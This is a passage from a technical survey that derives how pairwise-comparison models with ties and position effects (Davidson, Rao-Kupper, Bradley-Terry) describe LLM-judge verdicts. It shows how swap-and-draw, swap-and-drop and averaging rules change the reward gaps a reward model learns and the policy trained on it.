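| B | A | tie | s_B − s_A + b |
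| A | C | A | s_A − s_C + b |
| C | A | C | s_C − s_A + b |
| B | C | tie | s_B − s_C + b |
| C | B | B | s_C − s_B + b |

With Z(u) = e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2) + ν, David's model gives the first response a probability of e^(u/2)/Z(u), the second e^(−u/2)/Z(u), and a tie ν/Z(u). The likelihood is the probability of all six verdicts together. If they are independent, it is the product of the six probabilities. Most of the terms in the numerators cancel, which leaves

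L = e^(s_A/2 − s_C/2 + b) × ν² / [Z(u₁) × Z(u₂) × … × Z(u₆)],

where u₁ to u₆ are the entries in the last column.

The denominator depends on which responses were compared but not on the verdicts, which enter only through the numerator. There, each response's score is multiplied by half its net wins (wins minus losses). This equals its points (1 for a win, ½ for a tie) minus half its number of comparisons. A has 2.5 points from four comparisons, B has 2 and C has 1.5, so their multipliers are ½, 0 and −½. The term b is multiplied by half the difference between first-slot wins (three) and second-slot wins (one), and ν is raised to the number of ties.

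These totals are the sufficient statistics of the model, so once an analyst has them, the individual verdicts add no information about the parameters. Wins plus half the ties is the right summary in Davidson's model because the model places a tie halfway between a loss and a win, but it would not be right for every model of ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is a constant times P(i wins) × P(j wins). A tie therefore enters the likelihood as if each side had beaten the other, and the likelihood does not reduce to one total per response.

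Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make L as large as possible. For David's model, that happens when the expected totals equal the observed ones: 2.5, 2 and 1.5 points, two more wins for the first slot than for the second, and two ties. The symmetry of the points puts B exactly midway between A and C, so we can set s_B = 0, s_A = a and s_C = −a. Only three unknowns remain, and a few rounds of trial and correction give

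a = 0.65, b = 1.23, ν = 1.27.

According to these estimates, A beats B 61% of the time and loses 9% when A is first. When B is first, A wins 22% and loses 40%. Without a term for order, the same verdicts would put A only 0.53 above B, because C's win over A would count only as evidence about quality. For the baseball teams, where b was much smaller, adding the home advantage widened the gaps by only 2–3%.

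Six verdicts are far too few. The logarithm of L is −5.76 at the maximum and −6.59 if all three outcomes are always equally likely, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### When one score overrides the direct results

When every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a scoring system that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that this holds for any value of the tie parameter ν.

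An example from Butler and Whelan shows how strictly the model follows this rule. Each pair of three teams played four times, and the results formed a cycle. Team a beat c every time, c beat b twice and tied twice, and b beat a once and tied three times. The league table puts a first with 11 points, b second with 7 and c third with 6, and the fitted model ranks them in the same order. It gives b a 32% chance of beating c and a 23% chance of losing, although b had never beaten c.

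This helps with training labels if the cycle is noise, because the other comparisons correct it, but hurts if the judge really prefers c to b.

### Fitting the models and infinite scores

Computers find the maximum-likelihood estimates iteratively. The oldest method, which goes back to Zermelo, updates each item's strength by comparing its wins with the number expected from the current strengths. Hunter derived similar steps for the Rao-Kupper model, Davidson's model and the model with a home advantage. Each step never lowers the likelihood. In an analysis of a season of car races with 83 drivers, using a related model for rankings, this approach needed about 1/65 as much arithmetic as a modified Newton's method, the usual alternative.

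Under mild conditions, the log-likelihood is concave in the scores and the logarithm of the tie parameter, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The same is true of David's model, which analysts can also fit with standard software for multinomial logistic regression.

The likelihood may not have a peak, however. If a response wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. The same problem arises when every member of one group beats every member of another that it meets. Hunter had to leave out four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. If the data contain no ties, the estimate of the tie parameter ν is zero.

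Adding an order effect makes the problem more common. In another of Butler and Whelan's examples, four teams play five games. Teams a and b each win at home against the other, c and d do the same, and a wins away at c. The model without a home advantage gives a and b an even chance against each other, but the model with a home advantage gives all five results a probability of 1 by making both the home advantage and the superiority of a over c infinite.

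Preference data are especially prone to this because many prompts have only two responses. If the judge sees each pair once in each order and picks the same response both times, the estimated gap for that pair is infinite. If the judge picks the first slot both times, the estimated gap is zero, however strongly the judge prefers the first slot. Better estimates require more verdicts on each pair or an assumption that links the pairs.

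Software can report an infinite estimate as a finite number. The BradleyTerry2 manual includes a model of fights between lizards in which one animal has an estimated ability of 36.7 with a standard error of about 39 million. Presumably the estimate is infinite, and 36.7 is the value the program had reached when it stopped iterating.

Several methods keep the scores finite. BradleyTerry2 offers a bias-reduced fit, which slightly alters the likelihood. PlackettLuce, another R package, adds a penalty that acts like a few imaginary results. Glickman recommends a prior distribution for each score, which also lets an analyst use earlier ratings. All three methods pull extreme scores towards the middle, and with only two verdicts per pair, the result will depend heavily on the strength of that pull.

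Software support for ties is less complete. BradleyTerry2's main function handles order effects but not ties, which the manual suggests counting as half a win for each side. The manual calls this method crude but reports that, after rescaling, the results in its examples closely match those of more sophisticated analyses. Davidson's model explains the match. With ν = 1, counting ties as half-wins shrinks a small gap between scores to 67% of its true size and shrinks a gap of 3 to 64% of its true size, so the scores keep their order and nearly keep their proportions. The package also lists a separate function, GenDavidson, with arguments for ties and home advantage. PlackettLuce handles ties directly.

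### Later variants

PlackettLuce uses the Davidson-Luce model, in which Firth and colleagues extended Davidson's approach from pairs to choices among more than two items. A judge that picks the best of three responses can name one winner, a tie between two, or a tie between all three. The model weights a single winner by its strength. It weights a tie by the geometric mean of the tied strengths, multiplied by one constant for two-way ties and another for three-way ties. As in Davidson's model, the sufficient statistics include each response's total points, with one point for an outright win, half a point for a two-way tie and a third for a three-way tie.

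Hankin (2020) treats a draw as a third competitor that takes part in every match. If this competitor had a fixed strength, two strong players would draw less often than two weak ones. Glickman finds that strong chess players draw more often, and lets the tie rate and the order effect vary with the players' average strength.

A recent model was designed for AI judges. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked language models to name the features on which two texts differ and to say which text was stronger on each. A feature that the judge does not mention plays the role of a tie. Their model has two parts, a gate that determines whether there is a winner at all and a direction channel that determines which side wins:

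P(not a tie) = σ(f(d) + γ)

P(first wins, if not a tie) = σ(d + b).

Here d is the first text's advantage on the feature, f(d) increases with |d|, and γ sets how readily the judge mentions the feature. Davidson's model has this form, with f(d) = log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)), γ = −log ν and b = 0. The Rao-Kupper model does not have this form, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and the odds of which side wins.

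In David's model, order affects both the gate and the direction, which is why the tie rate in the earlier example was 26% in one order and 33% in the other. In Arnaudo and colleagues' model, order affects only the direction, so with Davidson's f and the same parameters, the tie rate would be 32% in both orders. Swap data can test this assumption. If judges call ties more often when the weaker response is first, position affects the gate too.

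The log-likelihood is no longer concave when position enters the direction term but not the gate. The log-probability of a win is the sum of a gate term and a direction term. With Davidson's f, the gate term contains log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)), which is convex in d, and the direction term contains the same expression with a minus sign and d + b in place of d. If position is in both terms or in neither, the two expressions cancel and the remainder is concave. If it is only in the direction term, they don't cancel, and the log-likelihood can have more than one peak. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that, for a single feature and a design that compares every pair, there is a peak near the true values that converges to them as the number of items grows. The proof does not cover the sparse designs they use in practice or guarantee that optimization from an arbitrary starting point will reach that peak.

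## What swap rules turn a judge's verdicts into

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each describe a single verdict. A pipeline that judges each pair in both orders combines two verdicts into one stored label, and the combining rule adds ties. The number of added ties depends on the quality gap, the position effect, and whether the judge repeats its errors when the order changes. Under swap-and-draw, the stored labels follow the Davidson model if the errors in the two orders are independent, and the Rao-Kupper model if they are identical.

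### The rules and their users

Zheng and colleagues used swap-and-draw for MT-Bench and measured GPT-4's agreement with human voters in two ways. The first measure kept every vote and treated inconsistent pairs as ties. The second kept only votes for a winner, which amounts to swap-and-drop. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time by the first measure and 85% by the second. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because random votes would agree 33% of the time by the first measure and 50% by the second, and the number of votes fell from 1,343 to 859.

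The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a training pipeline that used swap-and-drop. NVIDIA had a language model compare two responses in both orders and kept the pair only when the two verdicts matched. The judge could call a tie, but two matching ties leave no response to mark as chosen, so ties cannot enter such a dataset. NVIDIA used this method for its early rounds of preference data, then switched to ranking responses by a reward model's scores because the reward model was far more accurate when the better response was hard to identify (0.87, against 0.54 for the language model judge).

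*What Proves You Wrong*, a benchmark in which four language models propose research tests, uses a swap rule called order folding. A pair of proposals is stable if the same one wins in both orders, and order-sensitive otherwise. Of 1,200 pairs, 950 were stable, and only these entered the Bradley-Terry ranking. The published results still include the other 250, on the grounds that an average would hide the comparisons the judge could not resolve. Keeping them also made it possible to test the ranking in two ways. Scoring all 250 as ties left it unchanged, but awarding each pair to the lower-ranked model swapped first place with second and third with fourth.

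Swap-and-average appears in the work of Lee and colleagues, who averaged their judge's probabilities over the two orders before training the reward model. The judge had no tie option, so an even pair simply gets a label near one half. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the same average,

p′ = ½ (p_ij + 1 − p_ji),

where p_ij is the probability that the judge prefers i when i is first, and p_ji the probability that it prefers j when j is first. They either keep p′ as a fraction or cut it at one half to name a winner. With a constant b, the average always favours the response the judge prefers, even when the same slot wins both times.

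Wang and colleagues found that, for their small judge, combining the probabilities and then naming a winner raised accuracy but also raised the mean squared error against the reference labels from 0.240 to 0.265. Using a fractional mean instead gave the same accuracy with an error of 0.21 to 0.22.

Some pipelines use randomness instead. *FinTrace* judges each pair once in a random order and deletes ties. Zheng and colleagues call random placement the more aggressive approach and say it is effective at a large scale. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* lets its judge answer "no preference", because two solutions can both be right or both be wrong, and forcing a choice would add noise. It judges both orders and picks a winner at random when the verdicts disagree, which brings back some of that noise.

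The rules differ most when the judge can call ties. The table assumes that a pipeline averaging bare verdicts counts a tie as half a win.

| Rule | Opposite winners | One win, one tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-and-draw | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Swap-and-drop | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Swap-and-average | ½ | ¾ for the winner | ½ |
| Swap and toss a coin | Random winner | Random winner | No preference |
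| Order folding | Reported separately | Reported separately | Reported separately |

How explicit ties are handled matters more for some judges than others. In the data behind *DIAL*, tie rates ranged from 0.2% to 25% across judges and datasets. The model in *DIAL* has no tie outcome, so the analysis excludes ties, but counting them as half-wins led to the same qualitative conclusions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *CalibraEval* that deleting inconsistent judgments or calling them ties may discard useful information. We can see what is lost by working out the probability of each combination of verdicts.

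### Independent errors and Davidson's model

A judge that must pick a winner picks i with probability σ(d + b) when i is first and σ(d − b) when i is second. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent, the probability of each of the four possible pairs of verdicts is the product of the two verdicts' probabilities. Writing σ(z) as e^(z/2) / (e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)) gives all four products the same denominator, so their relative probabilities depend only on the numerators.

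| Outcome | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| i wins twice | σ(d + b) × σ(d − b) | e^d |
| j wins twice | σ(−d − b) × σ(b − d) | e^(−d) |
| First slot wins twice | σ(d + b) × σ(b − d) | e^b |
| Second slot wins twice | σ(−d − b) × σ(d − b) | e^(−b) |

Swap-and-draw merges the last two rows into a tie with weight e^b + e^(−b). This equals 2cosh(b), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a function that is 1 at zero and grows in both directions. The labels therefore have odds

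i wins : j wins : tie = e^d : e^(−d) : 2cosh(b).

This is Davidson's model with a gap of 2d and ν = 2cosh(b). The gap doubles because a response has to win twice. The share of pairs that become draws is

draw rate = cosh(b) / (cosh(b) + cosh(d)).

With d = 0.5 and b = 1, i wins twice on 30.9% of pairs, j wins twice on 11.4%, and the remaining 57.8% are draws.

Among consistent pairs, the odds of i against j are e^(2d), whatever the position effect b. A strong position effect makes consistent pairs rarer.

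Zheng and colleagues' results on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, fit this pattern. With ties and inconsistent pairs included, GPT-4 agreed with people 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude-v1 53%. Among votes for a winner, agreement was 87%, 83% and 84%, respectively. The judges differed more in how many of these votes remained, with 1,944 for GPT-4, 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude-v1, out of about 3,060 each. The agreement rates may converge partly because the pairs on which a weak judge is consistent are probably easier.

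Among inconsistent pairs, the odds of the first slot against the second are e^(2b), whatever the value of d. An analyst can therefore estimate the position effect b as half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, even when the pairs have different quality gaps. On Zheng and colleagues' 80 pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 favoured the first slot on 24 and the second on 4, so b is half the logarithm of 6, or about 0.9.

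An inconsistent pair still carries some information about quality, which swap-and-draw keeps and swap-and-drop discards. The draw rate falls as d moves away from zero in either direction, so an inconsistent pair suggests that the gap is small but doesn't show which response is better.

The formula also shows that many draws can occur without any position bias. If b = 0 and d = 0, each verdict is a coin toss, and two tosses disagree half the time. This 50% draw rate is the minimum for this kind of judge on equal responses. Chen and colleagues assumed the same rate when they added ties to DPO. Even with d = 3 and b = 0, 9% of pairs are draws.

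If the judge can also call ties, draws become much more common. Suppose single verdicts follow Davidson's model, with the gap replaced by d + b when i is first and d − b when i is second. With d = 0.5, b = 1 and ν = 1, the judge calls a tie 28% of the time when i is first and 33% when i is second, but swap-and-draw records a draw on 79% of pairs. Of those 79 percentage points, 28 come from opposite winners, 42 from a win and a tie, and 9 from two ties. The odds of i against j on consistent pairs are still e^(2d), but the weight of a draw now depends on d as well as b, so Davidson's model no longer fits exactly.

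### Shared errors and the Rao-Kupper model

A judge may instead make the same error every time it sees a given pair. Suppose its view of the pair is d + ε, where the error ε varies from pair to pair but not between runs or orders. The gap d is now an average over many pairs, such as two chatbots' answers to different prompts.

This judge picks i when i is first if d + ε + b is positive, and picks i when i is second if d + ε − b is positive. With a positive b, there are three cases:

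- If d + ε is above b, i wins twice.
- If d + ε is below −b, j wins twice.
- If d + ε is between −b and b, the first slot wins twice.

With a negative b, the second slot wins in the last case. Either way, a draw means that the latent gap is smaller than |b|. If the errors follow a logistic distribution,

P(i wins twice) = σ(d − |b|)

P(j wins twice) = σ(−d − |b|)

and all other pairs are draws. This is the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of α = |b|. Rao and Kupper had in mind a judge that cannot perceive a small difference. Here the judge may perceive the difference perfectly well, but the slot outweighs it.

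The table compares the two cases for d = 0.5 and b = 1.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| i wins twice | 30.9% | 37.8% |
| j wins twice | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| First slot wins twice | 50.9% | 44.0% |
| Second slot wins twice | 6.9% | 0% |
| Draw rate | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Two runs in the same order disagree | 38% | 0% |

In both columns, i wins 82% of the time when it is first and 38% when it is second, so data with one verdict per pair cannot distinguish the two cases. If the errors are only partly shared, the draw rate falls between 44.0% and 57.8%.

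Whether the judge's errors are independent or shared between the two orders matters most when the position effect is weak. When the two responses are equal and b = 0, half of all pairs are draws if errors are independent, and none are if errors are shared. With b = 1, the rates are 61% and 46%. With b = 3, both are about 91%, because position then determines almost every verdict.

Swap-and-average, a single random order and a coin toss after a disagreement all give i an expected share of 59.8% here, whether the judge's errors are independent or shared, because that figure depends only on the probabilities in each order. Swap-and-draw gives the same share if each tie counts as half a win. Swap-and-drop gives i 73% of the remaining labels with independent errors and 67% with shared ones.

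### Telling the two cases apart

Repeating a comparison without swapping the responses is the clearest test of whether errors are independent or shared. In the example, two runs in the same order disagree 38% of the time if the errors are independent and never if they are shared. Judging a few hundred pairs twice in one order and once in the other would easily show which case is closer.

A judge that always takes its most probable word belongs to the shared case almost by construction. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* worked this way. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 (Qwen3-4B) and 47 (Qwen3-1.7B). Swap-and-draw would turn those pairs into ties, and the Rao-Kupper model would describe them naturally, provided b were the same for every pair. That condition can be tested, because with shared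 errors and a constant b, every inconsistent pair favours the same slot. If a judge with no random variation sometimes favours the first slot and sometimes the second, its position effect must vary from pair to pair.

*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) reports a similar pattern after having GPT-4o and a Claude model judge medical answers three times in each order. Verdicts differed in about 4% of cases between runs in the same order, and in 17% between the two orders. GPT-4o was about twice as inconsistent as Claude within an order, but the two had almost the same number of differences between orders (394 and 417). Random variation between runs evidently explains few of the differences between orders.

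Judges that sample their words at random probably fall between the two cases. In Yagubyan's repeated trials at temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 of 29 questions. On another 8 questions, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the majority. The questions would not differ this much if every pair had the same gap and the errors were independent.

Stored swap results allow another test without repeated judgments. If errors are independent and the gap d is the same for all the pairs being compared, ν is at least 2, so the ratio of draws to √(wins × losses) should also be at least 2. In *What Proves You Wrong*, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 stable pairs and lost on 38, while 72 pairs were order-sensitive. The ratio is 72 / √(90 × 38), or 1.23. For the other five pairs of models, it ranges from 0.54 to 1.19. When the judge calls a tie, the pair counts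 as order-sensitive, which can only raise the ratio, so ties cannot explain why these ratios are below 2.

The judge in that benchmark ran at temperature 1, so its decoding was not deterministic. The shortfall probably arises because the proposals vary in quality across research topics. GPT-5.2 may be clearly better on one topic and clearly worse on another, and the verdicts in both orders reflect that difference. When comparing two models, this variation acts as error shared by both orders, even if the judge's own noise is independent. Under a Rao-Kupper model, the six sets of counts imply thresholds between 0.63 and 1.05. These thresholds also reflect the judge's explicit ties, so they are not estimates of |b| alone.

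### Counting both orders as evidence

Because the two verdicts on a pair share errors, they carry less information than verdicts on two different pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4-Turbo compared each model with a baseline on 350 prompts in both orders, making 700 comparisons per model. Averaging all 700 is reasonable, but a standard error that treated them as independent would be too small.

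If a verdict for i counts as 1 and a verdict for j counts as 0, the variance of a pair's total is v₁ + v₂ + 2c, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances in each order and c is the covariance between them. Treating the orders as independent sets c to zero. In the shared-error example, v₁ + v₂ is 0.384 and c is 0.069, so the true standard error is 17% larger than the one calculated under independence. When b = 0, the second verdict always matches the first, and the true standard error is 41% larger.

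For the position effect, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error rather than understate it, by 25% in the same example. The difference between i's win rates in the two orders has variance v₁ + v₂ − 2c, because errors common to both orders cancel out. Swapping the order is therefore an efficient way to measure a judge's position effect, but judging new prompts is a more efficient way to learn which model is better.

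For this reason, *What Proves You Wrong* treats the pair as the unit of analysis and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. Its pairs are not fully independent either, because each research topic supplies four proposals that form six pairs. Resampling whole topics widened the confidence intervals by a further 11–27%. Verdicts from different judges can also be dependent. In *DIAL*, 21 judges compared the same responses in both orders, so a single record could supply 42 AI verdicts but at most one human label. *DIAL* weights the AI verdicts adaptively to avoid treating them as 42 separate pieces of evidence.

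## What a reward model learns from labels made by each rule

Because a reward model scores each response without seeing its slot, position can reach the reward only through the labels. (Some pipelines use reward models that read both responses together, and these can have position effects of their own. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order moved one such model's score on an instruction-following benchmark by 46.2 points.)

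With unlimited data and the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model flexible enough to fit any gap learns a reward gap equal to the log-odds of the average label, even if each label is 1 or 0. To find the gap it learns from each rule's labels, we therefore compute the average label for a given quality gap d and position effect b, and take its log-odds. In practice most pairs get a single label, and the model can approach these averages only by pooling pairs it represents similarly.

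### Labels that average the two orders

For a judge that must pick a winner, a single random order, swap-and-average, and swap-and-draw with draws counted as half a win all give the same average label:

m(d) = ½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

Putting the two terms over a common denominator gives

m(d) = (e^d + cosh b) / (e^d + e^(−d) + 2cosh b).

The expression for 1 − m(d) has e^(−d) in place of e^d in the numerator, so the learned gap is

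g(d) = log[(e^d + cosh b) / (e^(−d) + cosh b)].

If b = 0, then cosh b = 1 and g(d) = d. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, the learned gap is 0.395.

The slope of g at zero gives the shrinkage of small gaps. Differentiating,

g′(d) = e^d / (e^d + cosh b) + e^(−d) / (e^(−d) + cosh b),

and at d = 0 this is 2 / (1 + cosh b) = 1 / cosh²(b/2) = 1 − tanh²(b/2) = 1 − D², where D is the net first-slot preference. Liu and colleagues derived this factor in *OSCAR* for the estimated sensitivity of a judge, and their tests on real judges match it closely. With D = 0.8, for example, small gaps shrink to 36% of their true size.

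D² is also the share of the variance in the verdicts that the order explains when the responses are equally good. *OSCAR* proves that the slope at any gap is one minus the share that the order explains at that gap. As one response becomes much better, it wins in both orders, so the order explains less of the variance and the slope rises towards 1. The shortfall d − g(d) therefore keeps growing with d but never exceeds log cosh b, which is 0.43 for b = 1 and 2.31 for b = 3.

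A balanced design still leaves a trace of position because d and b add on the log-odds scale, while the labels average probabilities, and the logistic curve between the two scales is not straight. This trace is negligible when b is small, because 1 − D² is then about 1 − b²/4. For example, a position effect of 0.2 shrinks a small gap by only 1%.

Averaging does preserve the ranking. The slot is what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the result for data that fit the Bradley-Terry model back to Zermelo.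 With a constant b and balanced orders, a better response has a higher m against every opponent, so it also has a higher Borda count.

The averaged gaps, however, do not add up exactly. Suppose A is 0.5 above B, B is 3 above C, and b = 1. The labels imply gaps of 0.40 between A and B, 2.61 between B and C, and 3.09 between A and C, but the first two sum to only 3.00. *DIAL* proves that, apart from exceptional cases, no single set of scores can reproduce the averaged labels once a judge has compared all three pairs among three responses. The mismatch here is small, and a reward model would learn scores that fit the three gaps approximately.

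Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage, because b cancels in the average of d + b and d − b, leaving d. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean log-odds correspond to 0.66 instead of 0.60. This method requires realistic probabilities from the judge. Bare verdicts have infinite log-odds, and if a judge reports 0.999 in one order and 0.2 in the other, the first number would dominate the label.

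When the judge can call ties, a reward model learns different gaps from the three kinds of label. Suppose verdicts follow Davidson's model with d = 0.5, b = 1 and ν = 1, and each tie counts as half a win. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena counted ties this way. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.30 from one random order or from the mean of both verdicts. It learns a gap of only 0.19 from swap-and-draw, which scores a win in one order and a tie in the other as ½ instead of ¾.

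### Hidden ties produce the same curve

Many labelling schemes force a choice even when the labeller sees no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to a reward model. They assume that preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model with threshold α, and that a labeller who would have called a tie picks either response with equal probability. The average label is then P(i wins) + ½P(tie). Under Rao-Kupper, i wins with probability σ(d − α), and wins or ties with probability σ(d + α), so the average is

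½[σ(d + α) + σ(d − α)].

This is m(d) with α in place of b. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the gap that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such labels, and is therefore the function g in another notation. They write θ for e^α and bound the error by log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which equals log cosh α.

A labeller who tosses a coin whenever the perceived gap lies between −α and α chooses each response with the same probability as one who adds α to a randomly chosen response and then picks the better of the two. A judge with a position effect of α does the latter when the order is random. If the pipeline discards the slot each response appeared in, no number of labels can distinguish hidden ties from a position effect. If it keeps the slot, the two are easy to tell apart, because only the position effect makes one slot win more often.

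The shortfall matters more when the gaps in the data are small. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. The gap, averaged over the ten models, was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of pairs. An error of a few tenths would be large relative to many of these gaps. But in their simulation with known rewards, a loss that modelled ties reduced the average error by only 0.02 to 0.04, even with θ = 10, for which the bound is 1.62.

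They also propose a correction for datasets without ties. Since g always increases, it has an inverse, which works out as

d = g/2 + arsinh(cosh α × sinh(g/2)).

A training loss of −log m(r_w − r_l), with α in place of b, would recover d, because it puts the reward gap through the same distortion as the labels. The published algorithm instead applies the inverse to the current reward gap and puts the result into the ordinary loss, which by the same reasoning shrinks the gap twice. With d = 0.5 and α = 1, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so any benefit in training must come from something other than recovering the true gap.

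### Labels from consistent pairs only

Swap-and-drop changes the gap in the other direction. If the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, the reward model learns 2d, the log-odds of i against j among consistent pairs. If the judge repeats its errors, it learns

log[σ(d − |b|) / σ(−d − |b|)],

which is about (1 + |D|)d for small gaps and d + |b| for large ones. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, this is 0.73. With no position effect, it is simply d.

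The rule also changes which pairs the reward model is trained on. With b = 1 and independent errors, the rule keeps 42% of pairs when d = 0.5 and 87% when d = 3. This makes no difference to a model that can fit every gap, but a real network with limited data will learn mostly from the easy comparisons.

### Fixed orders and features that predict the slot

If a pipeline always shows response i first, the reward model learns a reward difference of d + b, and if it always shows i second, the model learns d − b. With d = 0.5 and b = 1, these are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second case, the reward model scores the worse response higher, and more labels make the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

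The wider damage comes from other differences between the answers in the two slots. Suppose a pipeline always places a new model's answer first and an old model's answer second, and only the new model uses headings. The reward model's input includes the headings but not the slot. If it adds a bonus of b to every answer with headings, it reproduces the labels perfectly, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the mistake. It will then add the same bonus to any new response with headings.

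Headings can gain reward even when they are only partly associated with being first. If two responses are equally good and the one with headings is first in a fraction q of comparisons, the average label in its favour is ½ + (q − ½)D. With b = 1 and a 60:40 split, the reward model gives headings a reward of 0.19, although they don't make the response better. *OSCAR* gives a related example in which the better response is first only 40% of the time. With b = 1 and gaps of up to 1, the fitted sensitivity is 0.53, compared with about 0.8 for an even split and a true value of 1.

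A reward model can learn order effects as style preferences even when each model's response is shown first half the time. For example, a pipeline could show the old model's response first on all coding prompts and second on an equal number of writing prompts. The reward model could then learn to favour one model's style on code and the other's on prose. Order has to be balanced for each judge and each kind of comparison, which randomising the order of every pair achieves on average.

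In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain why more data does not fix such errors. DPO picks up an irrelevant feature if that feature differs on average between winners and losers, or if it correlates with a difference that matters. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, so more comparisons from the same source repeat them. A position effect combined with a fixed order creates the first condition.

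An experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how such a shortcut can fail. The task was to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in the training data the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. On new categories, the reward model often did no better than guessing, which would be right one time in five, probably because it had learned "not fruit" instead of "unlike the others". According to *DynaCF* (2026), training a policy on a reward model can amplify the reward model's shortcuts, since the policy will produce more of whatever earns the reward.

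A label of one half trains the reward model to score both responses equally. On a pair with reward gap r, the loss is log(2cosh(r/2)), and its gradient with respect to r has magnitude ½tanh(|r|/2), so training moves the gap towards zero. Training on a tied pair that differs only in its headings would therefore reduce the model's bonus for headings. Moya and colleagues construct ties for this purpose by altering only the irrelevant features of a response. In draws from swap-and-draw, the responses may also differ in quality, and training then shrinks the reward for quality too.

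### The learned gaps side by side

The table gives the gap that a reward model learns from unlimited labels by a judge that must pick a winner and has b = 1.

| Labels | Learned gap | d = 0.5 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order, swap-and-average, or draws as one half | g(d) | 0.395 | 2.61 |
| Mean of the log-odds in both orders | d | 0.5 | 3 |
| Swap-and-drop, independent errors | 2d | 1.0 | 6 |
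| Swap-and-drop, shared errors | between d and 2d | 0.73 | 3.89 |
| Always i first | d + b | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always i second | d − b | −0.5 | 2 |

The mean of the log-odds and swap-and-drop with independent errors are the only rows that scale both gaps by the same factor. The averaged labels keep 79% of the smaller gap and 87% of the larger one. This difference widens as the position effect grows, and with b = 3 they keep 19% and 36%. Swap-and-drop with shared errors increases the smaller gap by 45% and the larger by 30%.

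### From the reward to the policy

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The best policy, as given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ).

The policy's odds of producing i rather than j are thus the reference model's odds multiplied by e^((r_i − r_j)/τ). Only the ratio of reward to τ matters, so shrinking every reward gap to 79% of its size has the same effect as raising τ by 27%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust τ during training to keep the divergence near a target. This would cancel a uniform change in reward scale.

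In DPO, the constant β replaces τ. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference odds by the label's odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the value Liu, Ge and Zhu used, the true gap of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 150. Averaged labels would multiply them by about 50, and swap-and-drop with independent errors by about 22,000. An experiment that compares labelling rules at a single β therefore partly compares how closely each trained model stays to the reference model, so a fair test would tune β separately for each rule.

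No choice of τ or β can correct a scale that varies within the dataset. *BayesJudge* estimates position effects of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same stream of summaries. If these are on the log-odds scale, averaged labels would keep almost all of a small gap with DeepSeek, 92% with GPT-4o-mini and 32% with Claude. Suppose DeepSeek labels the factual prompts and Claude labels the writing prompts. An equal improvement then receives about three times as much reward on the factual prompts, so a policy that has to trade one against the other will favour facts because the judges' position effects differ, not because of quality.

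Uneven scaling also matters within a prompt, because averaging shrinks small differences more than large ones. The policy will therefore learn to avoid bad responses more readily than to choose the best of several good ones. Some developers deliberately make the reward scale nonlinear. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) does so to make further improvements to an already good response count for less. The nonlinearity that averaging introduces depends only on the judge's position effect.

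Some training methods depend less on the scale of the rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates each reward against the rewards of responses the reference model would give to the same prompt, so the results spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any transformation that keeps the rewards in the same order leaves the calibrated values unchanged. The calibration would remove the uneven scaling left by balanced labels, but it would not correct the reversed order that a fixed slot can produce.

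### Losses with position and tie terms

The alternative to correcting the labels is to describe the judge in the loss. For a verdict by judge k, the loss with a position term is

−log σ(r_w − r_l + z × b_k),

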